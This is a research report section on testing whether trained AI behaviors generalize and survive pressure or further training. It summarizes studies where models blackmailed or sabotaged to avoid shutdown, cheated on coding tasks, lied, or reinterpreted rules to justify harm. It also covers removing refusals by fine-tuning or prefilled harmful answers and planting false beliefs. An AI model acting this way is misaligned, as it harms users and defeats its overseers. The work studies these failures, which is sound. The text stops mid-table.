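A model's behavior may depend on the intended reason in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones. Researchers check for this with an out-of-distribution test, which puts the model in situations that differ in kind from its training data. New examples from the same source, like the test prompts in the HIPO study, don't count as out-of-distribution.

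### Designing the test

Researchers should state how a test differs from the training data. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* does this in a table that others could copy. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash to show a list of positive traits, mostly through single exchanges in which a user asks for advice about a difficult situation. They chose four tests that each differ from those exchanges in at least one stated way.

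| Test | Several turns | Tools | Main difference from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion validation | Yes | No | The model plays a therapist whose client has escalating delusions |
| Constraint violation | No | Yes | Pressure to perform conflicts with an ethical constraint |
| Agentic misalignment | Yes | Yes | The model handles email and faces a threat to its goals or autonomy |
| Audit agents | Yes | No | Another model adapts its pressure over five turns to provoke a violation |

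The intended reason for the behavior must still apply in the test situation. If a model learned to prioritize the system prompt from short English exchanges about formatting, a distant test could make a developer's rule conflict with a user's request thirty steps into a coding task. The length, format and task all differ, but the model should still follow the developer's rule because of the developer's authority. A system prompt that orders the model to deceive the user would be a poor test, because the model has a good reason to disobey it. If the model fails a test that changes several features at once, changing them one at a time can show which one caused the failure.

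The model must also still be able to misbehave. The training data that Google DeepMind added contained no tool calls, which sometimes made the model worse at using tools. A model that cannot use its tools may look like one that refuses to misuse them. Testers can distinguish the two by giving the model a harmless task that needs the same tools.

Finally, researchers must not use the test to train or choose the model. If they train 20 versions that all fail 10% of the time, and test each on a separate set of 100 prompts, the best version will typically appear to fail only about 5% of the time by luck. Google DeepMind used the audit agents to improve its method, and judged that tuning on any of the other tests would carry a much greater risk of overfitting. It is safest to keep one test unused until the model is final.

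### What zero failures can show

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If a model has zero failures in 300 trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would still produce 10,000 failures in a million conversations. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

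This bound applies only to situations sampled the same way as the test trials. If the 300 trials include 30 from each of ten task types, the bound for the mixture is 1%, but the bound for any one type is nearly 10%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) warns that averages can hide failures caused by shortcuts. A model that fails in 10% of tool-use tasks and nowhere else would have an average failure rate of 1% across ten equally common types, so researchers should report each type separately.

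The trials must also be independent, and repeated runs of the same prompt usually aren't. In the worst case, each prompt either always or never triggers the failure. Thirty runs on each of ten prompts then amount to only ten trials, and zero failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Prompts and training runs are separate sources of variation. For a failure rate averaged over *R* training runs and *P* prompts, the standard error is roughly

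√(σ²(runs) / *R* + σ²(prompts) / *P*)

where each σ is a standard deviation. Suppose failure rates vary by 4 percentage points between runs and by 30 between prompts. With one run and 900 prompts, the standard error is √(16 + 1), or 4.1 points. Using 9,000 prompts lowers it only to 4.0, but using four runs with the original 900 prompts lowers it to 2.2. The extra runs matter for claims about a training method, but not for claims about one released model.

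### Training close to the test and far from it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a problem in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The tests were honeypots, scenarios in which a harmful act would help the model reach its goal. The three main honeypots gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

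They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 synthetic honeypots similar to the tests, keeping only responses in which the model did nothing harmful. This barely helped, so they generated new responses with a temporary system prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed that prompt before training. The model still declined the harmful act in every example, but it more often discussed its values while doing so.

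| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful actions in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, good behavior with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last dataset is the most interesting because it differs so much from the test. In the training data, Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma, while in the honeypots Claude faces the dilemma itself and acts on its own with tools. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of data resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior, where training on honeypots had not reduced misalignment.

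Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behavior can work better than demonstrating the behavior alone. The two 30-million-token datasets support this fairly well, since both show the model declining. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset. For the advice data, the crucial step was having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, so the subject of the conversations did little by itself. But rewriting can change a response's recommendations and tone as well as its reasons. A cleaner experiment would change only the explanation. The explanations are also written for the user, so the results don't show that the model decides for the reasons it gives.

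The researchers tried many datasets on the same honeypots, so the lowest rates may partly reflect selection, which makes the broader assessment better evidence. Results from released models also suggest that broader testing is needed. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, though the two models differ in many other ways.

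Changing one feature of a scenario can also show whether the behavior depends on that feature. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The AI's name does not affect whether sabotage is acceptable, so the good behavior depended partly on an irrelevant cue.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this result on their current tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. Publishing a test also makes it less useful for later models, whose pretraining data may include descriptions of it. Anthropic pretrained the models in most of these experiments before it publicly described the scenario.

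### Memorizing the constitution or internalizing it

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. They saw a risk that a model would learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't directly mention blackmail scenarios and the stories didn't target them.

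To check, Kutasov and colleagues compared experimental models trained on different sets of these documents and then on a small amount of ordinary chat data. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions about values better and to blackmail less. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content".

The fall in blackmail is better evidence than the correlation. The document sets differed in size, and more documents could improve recall and behavior separately, so the two could rise together across models even if knowing the constitution did nothing to prevent blackmail. Comparing models with the same amount of training but different recall would be more informative.

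A model's recall can also improve without its behavior improving. Kutasov and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved factual recall but not scores on open-ended alignment questions, and they don't know why. At Google DeepMind, the first models trained on documents could list the intended traits better than before but didn't reliably show them in conversation. A recall test is therefore useful mainly for finding models that never learned the content.

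Even the successful Claude models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude character, which would fit the effect of changing the name.

### The same demonstrations can teach different values

A more direct way to test whether such documents shape behavior is to change the reasons they give and keep the demonstrations the same. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) did this with preferences about cheese. Its method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model reads synthetic documents about a model spec, a description of how it should behave and why.

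One experiment used two specs that recommend the same cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explains the preferences by a concern for affordability, the other by a fondness for American culture. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

No test about cheese could have distinguished the two models, but they differed on other subjects. The first preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less, so the conversations contributed too.

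Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. They fine-tuned the model on single-turn conversations. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can respond by leaking data or endangering an employee. The researchers say the test differs from training because the tasks are long and involve tools, the model discovers the opportunity for harm instead of being told about it, and behaving well conflicts with the model's own interests.

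| Harmful actions | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuned on good responses with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Trained on spec documents, then fine-tuned | 5% | 7% |

These averages cover four training runs. The improvement is large, but the test differs from the training data more in format than in content. Li and colleagues designed this spec to give guidance on self-preservation and protecting goals, which the test examines. A test of another kind of misconduct would show more about how far the effect extends.

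A test can also become too easy to show a difference between two methods. With enough fine-tuning data, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions with or without the spec documents. The methods might still differ on a harder test. The curves come from a single training run, and their error bands show only variation between tests, so another run could give different results.

The reasons in a spec also affected how models used its rules. With a spec that contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful acts in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length cut it to 12%. Evaluators would struggle to find this kind of misuse by only asking the model to state its rules.

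### When training selects a behavior for one context

A model can also get worse outside its training data while improving on that data. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that do this. An earlier version, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, appeared at an ICLR 2026 workshop.

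The researchers put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each of a set of multiple-choice science questions. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

The next step was reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, which rewarded correct answers but not the use of either name. Over five training runs, average accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions under label B. The original Gemma model scored 0.65, so the training apparently taught no new science. It selected Alice, who refuses whenever she sees label B.

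A simple model explains the selection. Let the language model be a mixture of fixed policies, meaning rules for responding:

π(*y* | *x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ πᵢ(*y* | *x*), where *w*ᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, and *w*ᵢ the share of policy *i*. If training changes only the numbers ηᵢ, following the gradient of the average reward gives

dηᵢ/d*t* = *w*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ − average reward)

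where *r*ᵢ is the reward that policy *i* earns on the training data. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. They also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger initial share pulls further ahead.

To apply this second result to internalization, suppose one policy follows the system role, another follows whatever comes first, and both earn full reward in training. In this simple model, training strengthens whichever policy was more common at the start, even if it is the shortcut. Real training can also change the policies themselves, so the result only suggests what may happen.

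The researchers built two larger examples. In one, a model trained on any three of six task types learned to refuse the other three. A test set drawn from the three trained types would show only improvement. In the other, the prompts contained a year. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks didn't help with 2027 tasks. Updating a model on recent data may therefore keep its measured performance high without improving its behavior in the next period.

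Barzdukas and colleagues planted these policies, so their results show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. The main result also held in three other models, including Gemma 3 27B, and when different sets of questions, rather than an artificial label, distinguished the two contexts. Models with planted policies would also make good positive controls for out-of-distribution tests.

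Sampling settings also matter. The study measured accuracy at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. This exaggerated small differences between the two characters' shares. With ordinary random sampling, accuracy in a preliminary run rose from 0.30 to 0.60, as expected from doubling Alice's share. A test at temperature 0 could miss a harmful policy that the model follows 30% of the time.

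### Measuring how deeply a model holds a belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in language models and tested whether the models believed them or only repeated them. The answer matters for the contrastive belief method, which relies on planted beliefs. Their three measures can also serve as a template for testing a trained behavior.

- **Generality:** The model should use the claim where it matters indirectly. One planted claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out.
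- **Robustness:** The model should keep the claim when told to examine its beliefs, when asked to criticize a text that contains the claim, and when a second model argues against it for four turns.
- **Internal representation:** The model's activations for the claim should resemble those for true statements.

One study tested three ways of planting 24 false claims in Llama-3.3-70B. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to statements such as "gravity follows an inverse cube law". The first method was a system prompt, the most persuasive of 20 candidates. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace one fact with another. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which used 40,000 documents for each claim and as many ordinary web pages.

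| Measure | System prompt | Model editing | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Mostly good | Poor | Mostly good |
| Robustness | Belief often collapses | Poor | Good except for some blatantly false claims |
| Standard truth probe | Claims mostly look true | Poor | Claims mostly look true |
| Stricter truth probe | Detects most false claims | Detects most false claims | Misses every event after the model's knowledge cutoff and 3 of 5 before it |

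The standard probe learned to separate true from false statements about ordinary facts. For the stricter probe, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and included 20 unplanted facts for comparison. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The planted true claims guard against a probe that merely recognizes planted material. Even so, detecting a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have responded to words of surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

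Direct questions missed much of the difference in how deeply models had learned a claim. Slocum and colleagues compared training on 40,000 paraphrases of a single text with training on 40,000 varied documents. Both worked about equally well on direct questions, but the varied documents led to much better results on indirect ones. Results also differed between tests of the same model. The model trained on a false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text about it.

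### Belief or role-play

A model that only plays along with a claim could also apply it widely and defend it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling a model to pretend that a false account was true. The model did well on open-ended questions and on multiple-choice questions that offered both the true and the false version, so those two tests cannot distinguish belief from role-play. When the researchers also told the model to scrutinize its reasoning, its scores fell sharply. The models trained on documents held up much better, and Slocum and colleagues conclude that these models were not simply pretending.

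This answers the objection well if a prompt creates the pretense, because another prompt can easily end it. But training might instead create a lasting habit of playing along, which an instruction to be critical would not end. The standard truth probe doesn't help here, because it also classified claims planted by a system prompt as true, even though the models abandoned many of them under pressure.

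Sutradhar and Roger accept in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) that behavior alone cannot settle the question. They trained Qwen3-8B to accept any claim placed in a marked field of the system prompt. A response counted toward the "belief rate" only if it acted on the claim and never cited the field as its source. On simple questions about claims absent from training, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

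They then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on a claim without citing the field, even in the model's reasoning. The belief rate rose further but became less trustworthy, because the model may only have learned not to mention where the claim came from. The same problem would affect a test of a behavior such as system-prompt priority if training had rewarded the responses that the test counts as success.

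For separate evidence, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the middle layers into the words they point toward. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong", which were common when the original model processed a false claim but rare in the trained models, including the one trained with reinforcement learning. This result is useful because the reward did not target the activations, but the lens would miss disbelief that the model represents in some other way. When a user repeatedly challenged the claims, the model trained with reinforcement learning also gave them up more often than models trained on documents about one claim each.

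Beliefs about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested, are often the ones that matter most in an alignment test. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model came to hold such beliefs. For these, they measured only whether behavior changed, and the model may have just gone along with what it was told.

A model that shows a trained behavior may have internalized it, or may only be playing a well-behaved assistant and might stop. Researchers can test this in situations where the two explanations predict different behavior. They can give the model another name or character, as Kutasov and colleagues did, or create situations where good behavior has a downside for the model. They can also plant a belief that would cause harm if the model acted on it, since a model that cares about avoiding harm has a reason to stop pretending to hold that belief. This last test assumes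 that the model still avoids harm while playing a role, which may not be true.

### Right answers without a changed preference

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested a simpler kind of inconsistency. They used three editing methods to change 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then compared how often the model wrote the new answer with how often it chose that answer in a multiple-choice question that also listed its original answer. They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it.

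| Model | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit made the model much more likely to write the new answer but only slightly more likely to choose it. A common scoring method would have made this problem even harder to see. It gives the model the correct words so far and scores only the next word it predicts, which raises RLEdit's score to 93.6%.

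Gu and colleagues call surface compliance pervasive, but AlphaEdit shows no such gap overall. However, the model's performance on general benchmarks declined with more edits. AlphaEdit passed the test of choice here but failed the test of generality in the study by Slocum and colleagues, probably because Gu and colleagues changed short, single facts, while Slocum and colleagues tried to plant detailed stories with many consequences.

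Low scores on the choice test can also have more than one cause. When the question offered an "uncertain" option, models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose it more often than the unedited model did, so the edits may have disrupted the model's knowledge without replacing it. The main experiments cover only one dataset and one 8-billion-parameter model.

The same comparison would work for system-prompt priority. Researchers could let the model respond to conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, then show it a reply that follows each and ask which is right. A model that follows the developer in its own response but chooses the reply that follows the user would show a mismatch like RLEdit's. Reblitz-Richardson found the opposite mismatch in models that judged an action wrong and then took it, so researchers need both parts of the test.

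## How to test whether the behavior survives pressure and further training

A trained behavior can extend to unfamiliar situations and still disappear when a user argues against it or a developer trains the model further. How strongly such a failure counts against internalization depends on the kind of pressure.

| Pressure | Example for system-prompt priority | If the behavior survives | If it fails |
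|---|---|---|---|
| Argument and adversarial prompts | A user insists for ten turns that the developer's rule no longer applies | It doesn't depend on having a cooperative user | Strong evidence against internalization, because the intended reason still applied |
| Unrelated further training | A company fine-tunes the model to summarize documents | Ordinary changes to the weights don't disturb it | It probably rested on something small and easily disturbed |
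| Training that rewards the opposite | The model earns reward for obeying users against the developer | It is hard to overwrite | Weak evidence, because the training may have replaced the reason along with the behavior |

Only argument and adversarial prompts test the original model. Further training changes the weights, so any test after it examines a new model.

A model should resist only bad arguments. For example, if the developer edits the system prompt to remove a rule, a model that follows the developer should stop enforcing it. A good test therefore includes some messages that give the model a valid reason to change course, so that it can detect a model that is merely inflexible.

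### Choosing a fair comparison

Almost any behavior gives way under enough opposing training, so a durability result needs a comparison model with the same amount of training. If researchers compare a model after a long reinforcement learning run with the same model before the run, any extra durability might come from the length of the run rather than from what it rewarded.

The two models should also behave equally well before the pressure starts, because otherwise the comparison can depend on how the loss is measured. Suppose model A follows the system prompt in 95% of conflicts and model B in 70%, and later training lowers both rates by 20 points. The losses are equal in percentage points, but A's odds of following the system prompt fall from 19:1 to 3:1, a much larger drop than B's from 2.3:1 to 1:1.

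Starting rates matter even more when the later training rewards bad behavior, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes. If a model misbehaves in 8% of attempts, a set of 16 independent attempts at a prompt has a 74% chance of including at least one case to reward. If it misbehaves in 0.3% of attempts, the chance is only 5%. The second model will usually learn the bad behavior later than the first, whatever its reasons for avoiding it.

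### OpenAI's beneficial-trait study

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether rewarding good behavior in realistic conversations also improves a model's behavior in other settings and makes it harder to corrupt. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote conversations that tested each trait in twelve domains, such as law, education and health, and each conversation had its own grading criteria. This data made up 5% of the reinforcement learning for one model, and OpenAI's standard data made up the rest. The baseline model was trained with the same amount of compute on standard data alone.

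The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the trait data, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. The significance tests account for variation between samples, but not between training runs.

In the health-only condition, the researchers replaced 5% of the standard data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behavior. They then tested the model on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the baseline on 17, with 14 significant gains and 1 significant loss. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Health advice and coding have so little in common on the surface that a cue specific to health is unlikely to explain this gain.

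Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested several rival explanations.

- **The conversations themselves:** They trained another model on the full set of trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The reward therefore mattered.
- **More refusals:** The trait-trained model refused more often on the alignment evaluations (23.9% against 13.2%). But when the researchers counted only prompts that neither model refused, it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations.
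- **Recognizing tests:** On 16 evaluations built from real usage data, the trait-trained model won 14, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The overall average implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Those evaluations also differ in subject and difficulty, but the gap leaves room for test recognition to explain part of the gain.

To test resistance to pressure, they put a persona prompt before each conversation in five health and mental-health evaluations. Higher scores are better.

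| Persona prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives misleading medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives prohibited mental-health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The misleading medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 64% and the trait-trained model's by 26%. The trait-trained model started with a higher score, but that difference can't easily explain a gap this large. The careful persona helped both models about equally, so the training had not simply made the model ignore personas. These results fit internalization well. However, all five evaluations concern subjects that the trait data covered, and a single prompt is mild pressure compared with a long argument.

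The fine-tuning result is weaker. The researchers trained models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall in the model without reinforcement learning | Fall in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

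The comparison model was a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the extra durability might therefore reflect only the longer training, and they call the evidence preliminary. Later papers can get this detail wrong. *It's Just a Small Weapon*, for instance, describes the baseline as compute-matched.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

That later paper, from November 2026, tested character training, which teaches a model to follow a written constitution, under more direct attack. The researchers taught gpt-oss-20b five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favor America. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so they are easy to track. The training used synthetic documents, then demonstrations, then reinforcement learning with a judge that checked answers against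 the constitution.

The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way, and penalized them for answering the same requests undisguised. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to new disguised requests.

| Model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | 0.3% in the version with bare rules | 60% | 85–91% |
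| Character-trained without the rule against harm | 0.3–0.7% | 59% | Not reported |

Character training delayed the harmful behavior but hardly reduced it in the end. The model trained without the rule against harm learned the behavior about as slowly, so that rule did not cause the delay.

A simpler cause may be that all the character-trained models in the table began with almost no harmful answers, so the new training had less to reinforce. The study doesn't test this directly. A good test would use a copy of the original model that starts at the same low rate without having learned a constitution. A low starting rate probably only delays the change, because in a separate run with another disguise, the original model began with no harmful answers and reached 96% after 150 steps.

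Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution on the other prompts further slowed the rise in harmful answers, but the character-trained models' rate still reached 65% by step 120. These models had retained their rules, since their reasoning before 92% of harmful answers included an argument that the rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. Putting the constitution back in the prompt lowered the rate of harmful answers, but it remained far above its starting level.

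In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on coding tasks. On one set of tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat. Some of what they had been taught did survive the two experiments:

- After the coding experiment, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original on a broader set of tasks, most of which did not involve code.
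- After the training on harmful answers, the original model lied more under pressure, while the character-trained models lied barely more than before.
- The cheese preference mostly survived both experiments.

The preference for America often faded, even when the added training did not reward the opposite. In another control, the researchers replaced the disguised harmful requests with harmless ones and kept the rest of the training the same. Harmful answers to disguised requests still rose to about the original model's starting rate. That rate is low, but training with no reward for harmful answers had removed most of the advantage that character training had given on this measure.

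The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, earlier training did little to protect the behavior that later training worked against, but other good behavior held up better. This pattern may also explain why the effects of constitution training and anti-scheming training survived further reinforcement learning in earlier reports, since the rewards there did not favor the opposite behavior. Other behavior was only partly protected in the November study, where every model took harmful actions more often in simulated workplace scenarios after the training on harmful answers. That study also covers only one 20-billion-parameter model, with one character-training run for each version of the constitution.

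### Safety training that mainly changes the first few words

Fine-tuning can remove refusals quickly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

To find out why, they compared chat models with their base versions on harmful answers written in advance. At each position in the answer, they calculated

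*D* = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log[*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

where *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token *v*. The difference *D* was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Safety training had mainly changed how the models began their answers. The base models could already continue a refusal once it had started. When the researchers made the base version of Llama-2-7B begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

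A model that refuses because a request is harmful should also stop partway through a harmful answer, since the reason still applies. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued with harmful content in 51.5% of cases. The usual tests let the model choose its own first words, so they would miss this failure.

The researchers also tested their explanation by repeating the fine-tuning with a penalty that discouraged changes to the first five tokens and barely constrained the later ones.

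| Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on | Harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning | With the first five tokens protected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Summaries of chats | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% |

This is good evidence that much of the model's safety depended on those few tokens. The table also shows that unrelated training can weaken refusals, though the size of the effect varies between models. In Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the rate started at 1.8%, and none of the three harmless datasets raised it above 2.9%.

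*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training has this effect. When a model learns to predict a token that it already gives probability *p*, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. If it gives a later word 0.98 because the refusal is already under way, the push is only 0.02. The proof assumes later probabilities close to 1, but the measured ones were closer to 0.5, so the real effect should be weaker than in the proof.

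Training can teach a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. When given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the fine-tuned model continued it 2.9% of the time, down from 51.5%. This training also made the model's safety more resistant to harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still undo it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer harmful openings in *Any-Depth Alignment*. After 500 tokens, a Gemma model with this kind of training refused in 47 to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

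The models still contained information about the harm. Zhang and colleagues inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn partway through an answer. A linear probe on the activations at those markers distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. Inserting the markers also made most of the well-aligned models refuse again. The models could therefore use the information to refuse, but usually did not do so in the middle of an answer.

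*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines how far refusal depends on particular words. It identifies 50 tokens, such as "cannot" and "but", that safety training had made more probable. In Qwen2.5-7B, raising these tokens' scores cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety depends strongly on these tokens, but blocking all 50 raised the attack success rate only to 41.5%, so the model could usually avoid a harmful answer without them.

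Some newer methods spread the effect of safety training over more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training lowers the log-probability of each harmful token. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction rose from 3.3 to 9.0, which corresponds to dividing the probability by about 8,000 instead of 27. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a change that lasts through the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts but stays small on general prompts.

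Depth in tokens is still only a rough guide to internalization. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training as shallow but deliberately keeps its own change near the start, in an assessment that the model writes before deciding whether to answer. If that assessment responds to harm itself, the model could decide early for the right reason. A change spread over a hundred tokens could also come from a model that reacts to alarming words throughout.

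### Durability is not the same as internalization

A durable behavior can have the wrong cause. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that misalignment can also persist through safety training, and that methods for entrenching good traits could entrench bad ones too. The 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents" found such persistence in bad behavior that researchers had planted. A harmless-looking shortcut may last just as well. For example, if a model favors whichever instruction comes first, further training in which the system prompt always comes first doesn't penalize that shortcut.

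It is harder to tell whether a model ever internalized a behavior that retraining can erase. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, both versions discussed and endorsed the charter about equally.

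One answer is that the model never internalized the charter. If 164 examples can outweigh so many documents, the charter had little influence on the model's choices, and the model's continued endorsement shows only that it could still recite the charter. In another experiment, the charter also had much less influence when reinforcement learning replaced the fine-tuning, even though none of the training examples favored profit over the charter.

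The other answer is that internalization describes what a behavior depends on now, and retraining can change that. If a model followed the charter for the right reason before the new examples, that remains true even if a later version follows profit. The 2% figure also understates the new evidence. Profit fitted all 8,192 examples, while the charter fitted only 98%, so a model that learns whatever rule fits best should switch. The charter may also have kept some influence, since the retrained model followed it more often when doing so cost less.

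The second answer is right about what the claim means, but fast erasure can still suggest that a behavior was shallow if researchers know how fast a shortcut would disappear under the same training. For system-prompt priority, they could use the positive control that favors whichever instruction comes first. They would match its compliance on ordinary prompts to that of the model under test, then reward both models for following the user's later instruction and count the training steps until each model's compliance with the system prompt falls to 50%. If the positive control's compliance lasts as long as that of the model under test, the behavior's durability is not evidence that the model internalized it.

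## How much evidence each kind of claim needs

A behavior can be durable or extend to unfamiliar tasks and still rest on a shortcut. Claiming that a model internalized a behavior therefore requires several kinds of evidence together, while weaker claims need much less. The standard below gives the minimum evidence for each of six ways to word a claim. It is original to this report, and no laboratory, journal or conference has adopted it.

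| Wording of the claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
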